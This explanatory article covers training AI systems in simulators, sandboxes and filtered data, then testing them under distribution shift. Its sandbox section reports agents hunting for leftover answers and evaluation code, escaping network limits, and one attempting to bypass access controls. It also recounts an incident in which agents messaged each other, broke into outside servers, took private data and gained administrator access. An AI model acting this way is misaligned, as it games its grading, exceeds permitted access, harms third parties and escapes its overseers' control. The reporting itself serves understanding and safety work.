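# Training AI in restricted settings and testing it on the wider world

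## The basic ideas of restricted training and wider testing

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often train a system in a smaller or simpler world than the one it will work in. They may train a robot's control software in a physics simulation before running it on the real robot, or train a language model on text from which they have removed certain subjects. A restricted setting is any training situation that deliberately leaves out part of what the system will later meet. The system then faces wider conditions, first in tests and later in use, and its behaviour there shows how much of its learning depended on the restriction.

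*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer security experiment that contains all of these steps. The researchers trained programs to defend an office network against an intruder, using a simulator that represents a network as an abstract set of machines, connections and possible attack steps. They then gave the programs a network of 37 virtual machines to defend, where an automated attacker worked for two hours while scripted users generated ordinary activity. The best of the programs consistently beat a hand-written set of rules. Five people experienced in reading security logs handled false alarms better than any program and had the lowest costs overall.

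### How a model learns

The models discussed here are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. A computer feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a leading general-purpose model, this is repeated over billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

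Language models are trained in stages, each with its own data and objective. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection. Midtraining follows, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection. According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), it is typically done to cover new subject areas and longer documents. Post-training then prepares the model for a use such as answering questions. Part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, a person or program scores the result, and actions that earn a higher score become more likely.

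Generalisation is success on cases that were absent from training. How much of it a developer can expect depends on where the new cases come from. The training distribution is the range of situations or texts a system learns from, together with how often each occurs. The wider distribution is the range it encounters after restricted training, in tests or in use. Distribution shift is the difference between the two. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example for language models. The question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be rare in the training text, and some models may get it wrong for that reason. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) describes modern language models as still brittle on data unlike their training data, and notes that the standard corrections deal only with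 observed differences.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, classifies shifts by what stays the same. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each input does not, as when a vision system gets a new camera. Under concept shift, the right answer itself changes, as when a new law changes the correct legal advice. The book also describes a failure that can occur even when one correct rule holds everywhere. Suppose a program learns to pick out damaged parcels from photographs. In the warehouse that supplied the photographs, staff put red stickers on nearly all the damaged parcels, so the sticker alone gives the right answer in 98 cases out of 100. Dents would give the right answer every time, but the sticker is easier to learn. In other warehouses the stickers have nothing to do with damage, so the program, which relies on them,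 is right half the time.

Restricted training deliberately creates a difference between the training data and the wider world, so the developer knows, at least roughly, what is missing. Knowing which misleading cues the restriction has left in the training data is much harder.

### Four things a developer can restrict

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what an AI system can affect and that the developer can reset. An agent (a model that acts through tools, such as a command line) can edit real files and run real programs there, and the damage from a mistake stays inside as long as the isolation holds.

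A simulator restricts which world the system experiences. It imitates a physical or social world closely enough to train in, but the system never encounters the parts of that world that the simulator's makers left out or got wrong. A simulator can run on a machine with no isolation, and a sandbox can contain a real environment instead of a simulated one. The two are easily confused because many projects use both.

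Data filtering restricts what a model can know by removing chosen material before training begins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists dangerous knowledge among the things developers remove at this stage, along with duplicates and private information. The weakness of this method is leakage, which occurs when the training data contains material that someone meant to keep out.

The remaining choice is the order of training. A curriculum is a deliberate sequence of training tasks, usually from easy to hard. A language model's training stages also form a sequence. The restriction in these cases is temporary, so the system may have trained on everything by the end. The question is then whether the order changed what it learned, or whether later training caused forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability.

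Developers accept these limits for practical reasons, and the network-defence experiment illustrates most of them. Its programs could switch a machine off or cut its traffic to the rest of the network. A learner that tried those actions at random in a working company would bring the company to a halt. Nyberg and colleagues had a virtual network available, but said they used a simulator to save time. One attack on the virtual network lasted two hours, so ten thousand practice runs, one after another, would take more than two years. The researchers had also built only one such network, which they wanted to keep for testing. Its operators could save a snapshot of every machine and restore it at any time, which is impossible in a live office. Developers can also measure performance more cleanly when they control what the system has already seen, because success on something new cannot then come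 from memory.

The idea is much older than today's AI systems. Alan Turing (1950), the British mathematician, estimated that writing out an adult mind as a program would occupy about sixty people for fifty years. To save time, he proposed writing a program that imitated a child's mind, which he hoped would be simple, and then educating it. A reward signal would make the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal would make them less likely, which is close to a definition of reinforcement learning. Turing thought the machine would need separate tuition, because the children at an ordinary school would make "excessive fun of it". He had already taught a few things to a small machine of his own, but he thought his method too unorthodox for this to count as a real success. He also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the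 pupil. Such a teacher has to judge what the pupil has learned by watching what it does, and what it does during lessons shows only part of that.

### A bound on error under shift

Low error in a restricted setting does not by itself imply low error outside it, but mathematics can say something about the gap. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper bound for systems that sort inputs into two classes, such as a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then serves a new user. They call the training distribution the source and the wider distribution the target. In its simplest form the bound is:

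target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + λ

Source error is the share of examples from the training distribution that a rule gets wrong. The distance depends on which rules the learner can represent. Any two of these rules disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and half the distance is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one of these rules achieves.

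Suppose a filter errs on 2% of source inputs, half the distance is 0.10, and the best shared rule errs on 0.4% of source inputs and 0.6% of target inputs, so that λ is 0.01. The filter's target error is then at most 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.13, or 13%, though it may be far lower. The same numbers illustrate the proof. On the source, the filter and the shared rule disagree on at most 2.4% of inputs, since one of them must be wrong wherever they differ. Moving to the target can raise that disagreement by at most 10 percentage points, to 12.4%. The shared rule is wrong on 0.6% of target inputs, so the filter is wrong on at most 13%.

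The actual error may also equal the bound. Suppose the parcel program can learn only two rules, one for stickers and one for dents. They disagree on 2% of parcels in the first warehouse and on 50% elsewhere, so half the distance is 0.48. The dent rule is always right, so λ is zero. If the program learns the sticker rule, the bound on its error elsewhere is 0.02 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.50, which is also its actual error there. Training barely penalises it for missing the dent rule, because the sticker rule is wrong on only 2% of parcels in the first warehouse.

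Some of the three terms are easier to measure than others. An ordinary test gives the source error. To estimate the distance, a developer can train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which doesn't require correct answers for either. The distance is greater when this classifier is more accurate. Ben-David and colleagues did this with Amazon product reviews, using programs that learned to tell praise from complaint in reviews of one type of product and then judged reviews of clothing. Programs trained on more distant products made more errors, as the theory predicts. λ is the hardest to measure because it requires correct answers for the target inputs, and a developer with plenty of those would hardly need the bound. Developers usually have to assume that λ is small.

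Restricted training depends heavily on that assumption, and *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a short proof of why. Suppose 10% of target inputs are of a kind that never occurs in the source, and imagine two worlds that match everywhere else but have opposite right answers for that 10%. The training data are identical in both worlds, so the learner ends up with the same rule in both, and in at least one of them it is wrong on half or more of the missing cases. This is true of any training method. The missing inputs have to be related in some way to the ones the system saw, and the training data cannot establish whether they are.

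The bound also fails as a certificate for a large neural network because its values are too large. Estimating the distance from samples requires a correction for sampling error, and this correction grows with the flexibility of the learner. Even for the review classifiers, which were simple, with 1,600 inputs each and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type, the correction in the theorem is about 9, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.10 would take roughly 100 million reviews of each type. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged that they had much too little data for meaningful values and instead used the theory to predict the shape of the error curves, which it did fairly well.

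Neural networks make matters worse because their flexibility, as the theorem measures it, grows at least in proportion to the number of weights multiplied by the number of layers. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) point this out in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*. Finding the exact distance would mean searching over every pair of rules such a network can represent, which is infeasible, and the available shortcuts underestimate it. Breitholtz and Johansson computed four more tractable bounds on two image tasks, handwritten digits and chest X-rays. They set up both tasks to be easy for the theory, so the right answer for a given image never changed and no kind of target image was entirely missing from the source. All four bounds still came out above 1, which makes them what researchers call vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low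 Data* (2025) reports that classical bounds for large language models are vacuous too. Some of the four bounds became informative when Breitholtz and Johansson used part of the training data to set a better reference point for the calculation, but the guarantee then covers an average over many slightly different networks rather than the single network a developer would release.

The formula is now used mainly to sort out what might go wrong. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), on choosing and adapting models for robots, uses it as a "structural analogy" to make the point that further training on the target changes what the model learns from but not the distance between the two distributions. Even the analogy has a limit. As *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, most of this theory assumes one fixed source and one fixed target, but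 the conditions a deployed system meets keep changing.

### Three kinds of test

Theory cannot supply the target error, so developers have to measure it, but a good score can come from a test that measures something else. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk et al., 2021) distinguishes tests by where the tasks come from. For example, the developer of a program that learns to find its way through mazes can test it on the mazes it practised on, on new mazes from the same generator, or on mazes of another sort, such as much larger ones or ones with doors.

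A program can pass a test on its practice mazes by memorising the turns, so success there shows only that training worked. Kirk and colleagues use the word singleton for setups in which training and test are identical. Nyberg and colleagues found this kind of test common in research on automated network defence; it can confirm that a program has mastered its problem, but cannot show how the program responds when the problem changes. Success on new mazes from the same generator rules out plain memorisation, and the error rate on them estimates the source error in the bound above. These mazes do not reveal whether the program relies on a shortcut such as the sticker, because a shortcut that works throughout the training distribution works on them as well. Only mazes of a different kind give evidence about target error, and only for the particular change the developer thought to make.

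A test can be mislabelled without anyone noticing. If test questions have found their way into a model's training text, a test that seems to use new tasks is actually repeating training tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names this contamination as one reason why test scores give limited insight into real-world performance. A test on a different kind of task can also be narrower than it sounds. The 37-machine network was a step beyond the simulator, but its users followed scripts and its attacker was a program, so the results are weaker evidence about a live company under attack by people. Some tests come closer to real use, such as deployment simulation, which replays earlier real conversations with a new model. The choice of score also matters, because a system can keep its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.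 A test that checks only whether the program can still get through a maze would miss this failure.

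## Sandboxes in which software agents learn

A language model can learn to answer questions from stored text, but an agent also has to learn what its actions do, so it needs a computer to act on. Because it will give that computer many bad commands during training, developers give each attempt at a task its own sandbox. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the system that the Chinese company DeepSeek built for this purpose, and *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes a similar service at Amazon.

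### One round of training

Suppose the task is to repair a fault in an existing program. The round begins with an image, which is a saved copy of a disk containing the operating system, the faulty program and the necessary tools. DeepSeek builds its images from read-only layers, and whatever the agent writes goes into a separate layer on top, so the original stays intact. Most of its sandboxes are containers or small virtual machines. Containers start quickly but share the kernel, the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so it is better isolated, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly.

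The model reads the task and writes a command, such as one that lists the program's files. The sandbox runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next command. Edited files and running programs persist from one command to the next. The sandbox is idle for most of this time, waiting for the model. In the Amazon traces that Yan and colleagues sampled, this waiting took up 74–91% of a sandbox's lifetime.

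When the agent stops, a checker scores the result. Amazon's system extracts the agent's changes to the program, applies them in a second sandbox started from the same image, and runs the tests there. The second sandbox doesn't include any other changes the agent made to the first, whether deliberate or accidental.

The score then has to become a change in the weights. Amazon's training runs use a method called group relative policy optimisation, in which the model attempts the same task several times and the training program compares the attempts with one another. Alibaba's MAI-UI Team uses a variant of it for an agent that operates phones and computers, and the team's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives the central formula, which is essentially:

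advantage of an attempt = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of 16 attempts pass and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. The update strengthens or weakens the choices made in each attempt roughly in proportion to its advantage. If all 16 attempts pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the choice of task difficulty matters a lot.

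Finally the system deletes the sandbox, and the next attempt starts from the saved image. Cleaning a used sandbox instead is difficult because the usual commands for undoing changes to a code repository do not restore installed packages, system folders or background processes. Amazon can reuse its grading sandboxes, so its software compares each used sandbox with a record made when the sandbox was new. The check required a fresh sandbox in 8 of 64,199 cases on one collection of programming tasks and in 23.7% of cases on another.

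### Scale and variety

One unit of DeepSeek's system, with about 160 machines, starts around 3 million sandboxes on a typical day and has had more than 380,000 open at once. It can run this many because about 90% of the sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the processing power reserved for them. A single machine has held 3,200 containers. Amazon's service created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs during two weeks in October 2026.

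The number of sandboxes is a poor measure of the breadth of the training distribution. Amazon's runs averaged about 26,000 sandboxes each but drew on only 24 to 88 task images, so the model repeatedly saw the same few dozen starting points. DeepSeek's containers drew on 102,171 different task workspaces in one week, but these were spread across many jobs.

People cannot build environments by hand in such numbers, so DeepSeek has agents build them. An agent sets up the software in a sandbox and saves a snapshot, which becomes the starting point for later training. Alibaba's team similarly has agents fill simulated phones with data. One phone might hold the emails, photos, files and appointments of an imaginary doctoral student who is about to submit a paper, all consistent with one another. Another model then invents tasks for that phone, and coding agents write a checker for each task that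 inspects the phone's final state. This produced about 10,000 tasks with working checkers, and up to 10,000 sandboxes can run them at once.

### Keeping the answers out

Building an environment usually requires a correct solution to test it with. Leaving a copy behind is a form of leakage, because an agent that finds it can pass without solving the task, and the training update then rewards the agent for searching for it. DeepSeek gives separate accounts to the agents that build environments and the agents that learn in them, and it deletes material left over from construction before saving the image.

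Huang and colleagues report that agents still searched log files and internal communication channels for leftover answers. Agents also looked outside the sandbox for published versions of the software they were supposed to write. DeepSeek responded by restricting access to those files and channels and limiting each task to a list of permitted network addresses. Huang and colleagues concede that checking the final output cannot reliably show whether the agent solved the task in the intended way.

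Cutting off the internet has a drawback too, because it makes some correct solutions fail. Yan and colleagues ran the reference solutions to 500 programming tasks under several conditions. The verdict on 15 tasks depended on the conditions, and for 11 of those it changed when the sandbox had no outgoing connection. Amazon now tests the checker before training starts by confirming that the reference solution passes and an empty answer fails under the settings the training run will use. The empty answer passed on two of the 500 tasks, so an agent could have earned full marks on them by doing nothing.

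### Whether the learning carries over

An agent that improves on its practice tasks may have learned those tasks, that sandbox, or something more general. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities with a very plain sandbox containing a standard operating system, Python and some scientific software. The model could run commands, edit files and declare itself finished.

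The training tasks were unrelated to programming. Each came with background material, such as encyclopaedia articles, fiction or news, that the model needed to answer a question. The researchers put this material in files inside the sandbox, sometimes among irrelevant files, so the model had to find what it needed. A fixed rule scored only the final answer. For comparison, the researchers trained copies of a small model, with 4 billion weights, on mathematics problems, on software repair, and on the same general tasks with the background material placed directly in the prompt. The table gives the small model's test scores in per cent, with a sandbox available during the test.

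| Training tasks | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Following instructions | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 25.6 | 49.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 29.0 | 11.2 |
| Mathematics | 51.0 | 31.4 | 60.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 | 37.0 | 15.2 |
| Software repair | 36.5 | 21.2 | 47.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 33.0 | 17.4 |
| General, material in prompt | 37.7 | 26.4 | 58.4 | 16.6 | 15.1 | 34.3 | 16.2 |
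| General, material in files | 53.3 | 30.3 | 63.3 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 38.7 | 12.8 |

Training on software repair helped most with software repair and hardly at all elsewhere. The average of the other six scores was about 26 both before and after. Training on mathematics raised that average to 34, and training on general tasks with files raised it to 36. The three training collections differ in more than their subject, so the table cannot show why coding transferred so poorly.

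The comparison between putting the material in files and putting it in the prompt is much better controlled, because the tasks were the same. Cheng and colleagues credit the better results with files to the need to explore. Five of the seven scores support this explanation, but the scores for biomedicine and software repair were higher with the material in the prompt. They also trained the model on the general tasks without a sandbox. That version averaged 28 on the six subjects when it later had a sandbox, compared with 31 for the version trained in a sandbox with everything in the prompt.

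Part of the improvement only made up for points the small model had lost by using the sandbox. Before training, it scored 46.0 in mathematics without a sandbox and 32.5 with one. It averaged 23.7 turns per task and seldom used the tools helpfully. After training, it averaged 7.0 turns and scored 53.3 in mathematics, about 7 points above its original score without a sandbox. A larger model that already used the sandbox well gained much less. Its average across the six subjects rose by about 2 points, nearly all of it from long documents, the test most like its training.

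Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, took the opposite approach and used a detailed, realistic environment. Corecraft simulates the customer-support department of a fictional computer-parts shop. An agent uses 23 tools to work with more than 2,500 linked records, such as those of customers, orders and products. In one task, an agent might check whether the parts in a customer's order are compatible, propose a replacement and calculate the new price. Experts wrote criteria for each task, and a language model judged how many the agent's answer met. The reward in training was the share of criteria met, but an answer passed the tests only if it met all of them.

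The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion weights, on a single pass through 1,000 tasks. Its pass rate on 150 other tasks from the same shop rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. Those tasks came from the training distribution, so the results from other environments are more interesting. On τ²-Bench Retail, a test of customer service in a different simulated shop, the model improved from 68.7% to 76.1%. On Tool Decathlon, which has 108 tasks and 604 tools for work as varied as marking assignments and managing servers, it improved from 18.8% to 25.6%. It solved 19 of those tasks in all three runs, up from 10 before training. Its scores on two tests of simpler tool use rose by 2.0 and 4.5 points.

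Mehta and colleagues credit these gains to varied tasks, expert criteria and realistic work, but they did not test any of the three separately. They leave a comparison with simpler or less realistic versions of the shop to future work. Until someone makes that comparison, the results fit equally well with the idea that practice with almost any set of tools would have helped. The researchers work for Surge AI, which makes the environment, and they trained only one model.

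Results from an artificial environment also suggest that training environments need not be realistic. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to train agents that build machine-learning programs. Each time such an agent tries an idea, its program has to train on data, which took an average of 196 seconds on the original tasks. The researchers used language models to turn 60 real tasks into 848 invented ones with only 50 to 200 data points each. A task about recognising animals might become one about road damage, with a hidden mathematical rule that determines the right answers. Running a program on the invented tasks took 14 seconds.

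An agent could earn a reward of 0.1 for keeping to the required format, 0.3 for a valid set of predictions, and up to 0.6 more for passing four levels of quality, named after the median, bronze, silver and gold levels in data-science competitions. A well-formatted answer that reached bronze but not silver would score 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. Zhou and colleagues found that rewarding these separate steps worked better than rewarding only the final result.

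The researchers tested the models on 22 real competitions and also varied the agent framework, the program around the model that decides what the model sees and how its work proceeds. Training had used a framework called ReAct. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. The examples here were transcripts of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, working on the 60 original tasks. The table converts the researchers' percentages into the number of competitions in which each model earned a medal.

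| Model size and framework | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion weights, ReAct | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 14 billion, AIDE | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 14 billion, AIRA | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 30 billion, ReAct | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 30 billion, AIDE | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 billion, AIRA | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Differences of one or two medals could easily be luck, and the larger model gained nothing with AIDE. A second test, with 62 competitions, shows a clearer contrast. With MLE-Agent, another framework new to it, the larger model produced valid entries 71.0% of the time before any training, 17.7% after fine-tuning and 83.9% after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned habits that suited the framework in its examples but hurt its performance in others. However, the fine-tuned models learned from 60 tasks and the reinforcement-learning models from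 848, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the training method and how much from the amount and variety of practice.

Small changes to the training setup can complicate comparisons between models. Yan and colleagues at Amazon trained six pairs of models. In each pair, one model was trained with the original grading system and the other with a revised version that checked tasks beforehand and reused sandboxes. On tasks kept out of training, the models trained with the revised version scored 2.33 percentage points lower on average. They could not say which change was responsible, because the revision had also removed three training tasks and altered access to the sandboxes.

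Most of these tests are restricted settings too, with simulated customers or past competitions. Alibaba's team found the gap between sandbox and reality especially wide on phones, where real apps change their layout, ask for permissions, show unexpected pop-ups and lose their connection. The team therefore also trained and tested its agent on more than 100 physical phones with over 150 apps. A language model reviews each attempt to decide whether the agent or the phone was at fault, since a failed connection is not evidence about the agent's choices. The finished agent completed 92.2% of more than 400 tasks on real phones, in a test that the team wrote itself. It scored 82.1% on a simulated phone, but the tasks were different, so comparing the two scores does not measure the gap between sandbox and reality.

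### When isolation fails

People who train agents in a sandbox assume that the agents' actions stay inside it. Amazon's engineers tested that assumption on six sandboxes labelled as having no outgoing internet access. All six reached the internet, because only a modified version of the software installed the block. The service now rejects the label unless it installs the block itself. In an earlier check, an unrelated program on the same cluster could run commands inside the sandboxes, which in a grading sandbox would have been enough to change a score. Amazon added a separate access key for each sandbox, but its containers still share a kernel, and Yan and colleagues do not claim that they would withstand an attack from a malicious neighbouring container.

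Agents also test the sandbox's limits. At DeepSeek, one agent tried to get around the new access controls, which damaged a file system and forced it to shut down. Another crashed the kernel with an ordinary file search but showed no sign of meaning harm.

A much larger failure began at OpenAI in May 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes training runs for unreleased research models in which agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, although many of their sandboxes should have allowed neither. An internal team saw some of this in late May. When the agents' activity brought down a shared internal service in early July, the people leading the response did not know how significant the earlier signs were. They closed the weaknesses they knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. By 8 July, agents could again exchange messages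 and reach the internet.

The tests measured skill at attacking software, and OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Each task required an agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents looked for solutions on outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July. The incident did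 not affect OpenAI's customer data.

Here too, behaviour learned in training seems to have carried over to the tests. OpenAI found that, in a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, agents had searched increasingly often for hidden files and evaluation code, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. The company thinks this may have made the model more inclined to do the same during the tests. Unauthorised messages had also become more frequent during training. OpenAI believes this habit developed from other exercises, in which agents were allowed to work together.

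OpenAI quarantined the model's weights, delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and began building more isolated sandboxes with less internet access. It also put more computing power into monitoring the models' written reasoning so it could intervene sooner. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened and attacked its research environments. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the company's first pause in any part of its AI development over safety concerns. The July incident was one reason for the pause. Another was that an unreleased model called Astra, which OpenAI says was not involved in the incident, had reached the level of cybersecurity risk at which the company's policy called for a pause. When OpenAI described the pause,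 its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs tested the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

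## Simulated physical worlds and the gap to reality

A software agent can practise on a real computer because its operator can restore the computer from a saved copy, but nobody can restore a robot's surroundings that way. *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), points out that real attempts use up time, energy and equipment, and that a person often has to put everything back in place afterwards. A failed attempt may also break something. Reinforcement learning makes these problems worse because it can need millions of samples of experience.

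A physics simulator calculates how objects move when a robot pushes, grips or drops them, and it can run many copies of a scene at once, faster than real time. In a well-known OpenAI experiment, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) trained a robot hand using 384 machines that together produced about two years of simulated experience per hour.

### What simulators get wrong

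Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define the reality gap as the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. They distinguish it from the performance gap, which concerns a particular policy. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action:

performance gap = | average score in simulation − average score in reality |

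A policy can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap if it doesn't depend on the things the simulator gets wrong. A small reality gap can also produce a large performance gap. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works in the simulator, so a policy may learn a skill that exploits a small error in the simulated physics and doesn't work on the real robot.

Some errors are in what the robot senses. Simulated images differ from real ones in lighting, surface texture and lens distortion, and other sensors can be even harder to imitate. OpenAI's hand had pressure sensors in its fingertips, but their readings varied with air pressure and temperature as well as with force. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore didn't give the policy those readings, and instead tracked markers on the fingertips with external cameras. The tracking system sometimes lost a marker for a moment, so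 the simulator occasionally froze a marker's position to imitate this.

Simulators also get some of the physics wrong. Most robot simulators treat objects and robot parts as perfectly rigid, but real ones bend and vibrate. Contact is especially hard to simulate because real surfaces deform under pressure and alternate between sticking and slipping. A grasp that holds in a simplified model may therefore slip in reality. Even with the right equations, a simulation will be inaccurate if its values for mass and friction are wrong, and some of these values change as parts wear out or warm up.

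Motors also cause trouble because they respond late, their gears have some play, and they weaken when the battery voltage drops. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up project at OpenAI, compared the real hand with the simulated one by sending both the same commands, and the fingers moved visibly differently. The last two joints of each simulated finger bent by about the same amount, whereas on the real hand one bent before the other. The team added tendons and pulleys to the simulation and adjusted its settings to match the recorded movements, which significantly improved performance.

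### Training in many worlds at once

More careful measurement narrows the reality gap but cannot close it. Domain randomisation accepts that the simulator is wrong and varies its settings at random, so that the policy cannot depend on any one version of the world. Formally, the training program looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from μ

Here ξ is one complete set of simulator settings, such as a particular mass, friction and motor strength. J(π, ξ) is the policy's expected total reward in a simulator with those settings, μ is the distribution from which the program draws the settings, and E is the average over the draws. The formula doesn't include the real world, which the developer hopes will be enough like the simulated worlds for the policy to work there.

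In the 2018 experiment, the hand had to turn a block to a target orientation. The reward at each step was the reduction in the remaining angle, with a bonus of 5 for reaching the target and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block. Every attempt took place in a new simulated world. The block's size varied by up to 5% from its normal value, the masses of the block and the hand's parts by up to 50%, and friction by up to 30%. The simulator also added motor delays and small random pushes. A separate network learned to locate the block in images with random colours, lighting and camera positions.

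The physical settings stayed fixed throughout an attempt, and the policy had a memory, so it could use its first few movements to detect how heavy the block was or how fast a finger could move, and then adjust. Andrychowicz and colleagues credit this memory, along with the randomisation and the scale of training, for the policy's ability to turn a block in the real hand without any real-world training.

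Someone still had to choose the ranges. Narrow ranges may exclude the real-world values, but the policy may never start learning if the ranges are too wide. Akkaya and colleagues introduced automatic domain randomisation, which creates a curriculum by starting with narrow ranges and widening them as the policy improves. For example, if friction currently varies between 0.9 and 1.1 times its normal value, the program tests the policy at 1.1 and raises the upper limit slightly once the policy succeeds often enough there.

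With automatic domain randomisation, the robot hand learned to manipulate a Rubik's cube in simulation and then solved a real one. Existing software worked out the moves, so the policy only had to carry them out. The real test was also a restricted setting, because the hand operated inside a cage with motion-tracking equipment and, in some experiments, the cube contained sensors that reported the angles of its faces. The method is still in use, and *EigenDEXplore* (2026) describes training a simulated hand with it for 2 billion time steps.

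### How much randomisation helps

Transfer from simulation now works well for some kinds of robot. Aljalbout and colleagues cite four-legged robots that cross difficult ground and small drones that have beaten human champions in races. Handling objects is harder because it depends so much on contact.

In *RoboSeek*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm for household tasks in simulated copies of real scenes. They tested the real arm on four tasks, with 20 trials each, and repeated the tests after removing parts of the method. The table gives success rates in per cent.

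| Task | Simulation | Real robot | Real robot, no randomisation | Real robot, plain joint angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brushing oil on skewers | 90 | 70 | 20 | 30 |
| Pouring milk | 95 | 90 | 50 | 45 |
| Scooping cereal | 90 | 75 | 40 | 40 |
| Pouring food from a pan | 80 | 60 | 20 | 35 |

In total, the full method succeeded in 59 of 80 real trials, and the version without randomisation succeeded in 26, a large difference even with so few trials per task. The full method also describes each joint's angle by its sine and cosine, which avoids a sudden jump between 359 and 0 degrees. Without this encoding (last column), the robot succeeded in 30 trials, so the transfer depended on the encoding as well as randomisation. Peng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to physical properties that the policy had learned incorrectly. When scooping cereal, for example, the arm sometimes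 moved too fast or applied too much force.

More variation in training doesn't always help. *AffordSim* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies in simulation to put a banana on a plate, and changed how widely the objects' starting positions varied during training. On the real robot, the positions always varied within a 10-centimetre window. The table shows successes in 10 real trials for the two best policies, both of which started from pretrained models that connect images and language to actions.

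| Range of positions in training | Simulated demonstrations | π0.5 | VLA-adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 cm | 300 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 cm | 675 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 5 | 4 |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 4 | 4 |

Training on a range wider than the real one seems to have helped up to 20 centimetres, but then the improvement stopped. The drop from 5 to 4 is a difference of one trial, so it is not evidence that the widest range did harm. The researchers also added demonstrations as they widened the range, to keep them equally dense, so some of the earlier gain may have come from the extra data. That makes the plateau more striking, because more than twice as many demonstrations brought no further improvement.

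The kind of variation also matters. With varied backgrounds, positions and lighting, π0.5 succeeded in 5 of 10 trials. It succeeded in only 1 when the positions were fixed, and in 3 when the backgrounds were fixed. Its success rate averaged 25% across four real tasks with 10 trials each, so these policies were still far from reliable.

Developers can also measure the robot instead of varying the simulator. Rizvi and Tomar (2026) compared the two approaches in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, using a simulated pendulum as the "real" system. The training program started with a mass and length of 1.0 and had no access to the true values, which were 2.0 and 1.5. A policy trained on the wrong values scored −771 (scores closer to zero are better). Training over a very wide range that included the true values raised the score only to −749. The score rose to −344 when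 the program instead estimated the mass and length from ten short recordings of the target pendulum and trained on those estimates alone.

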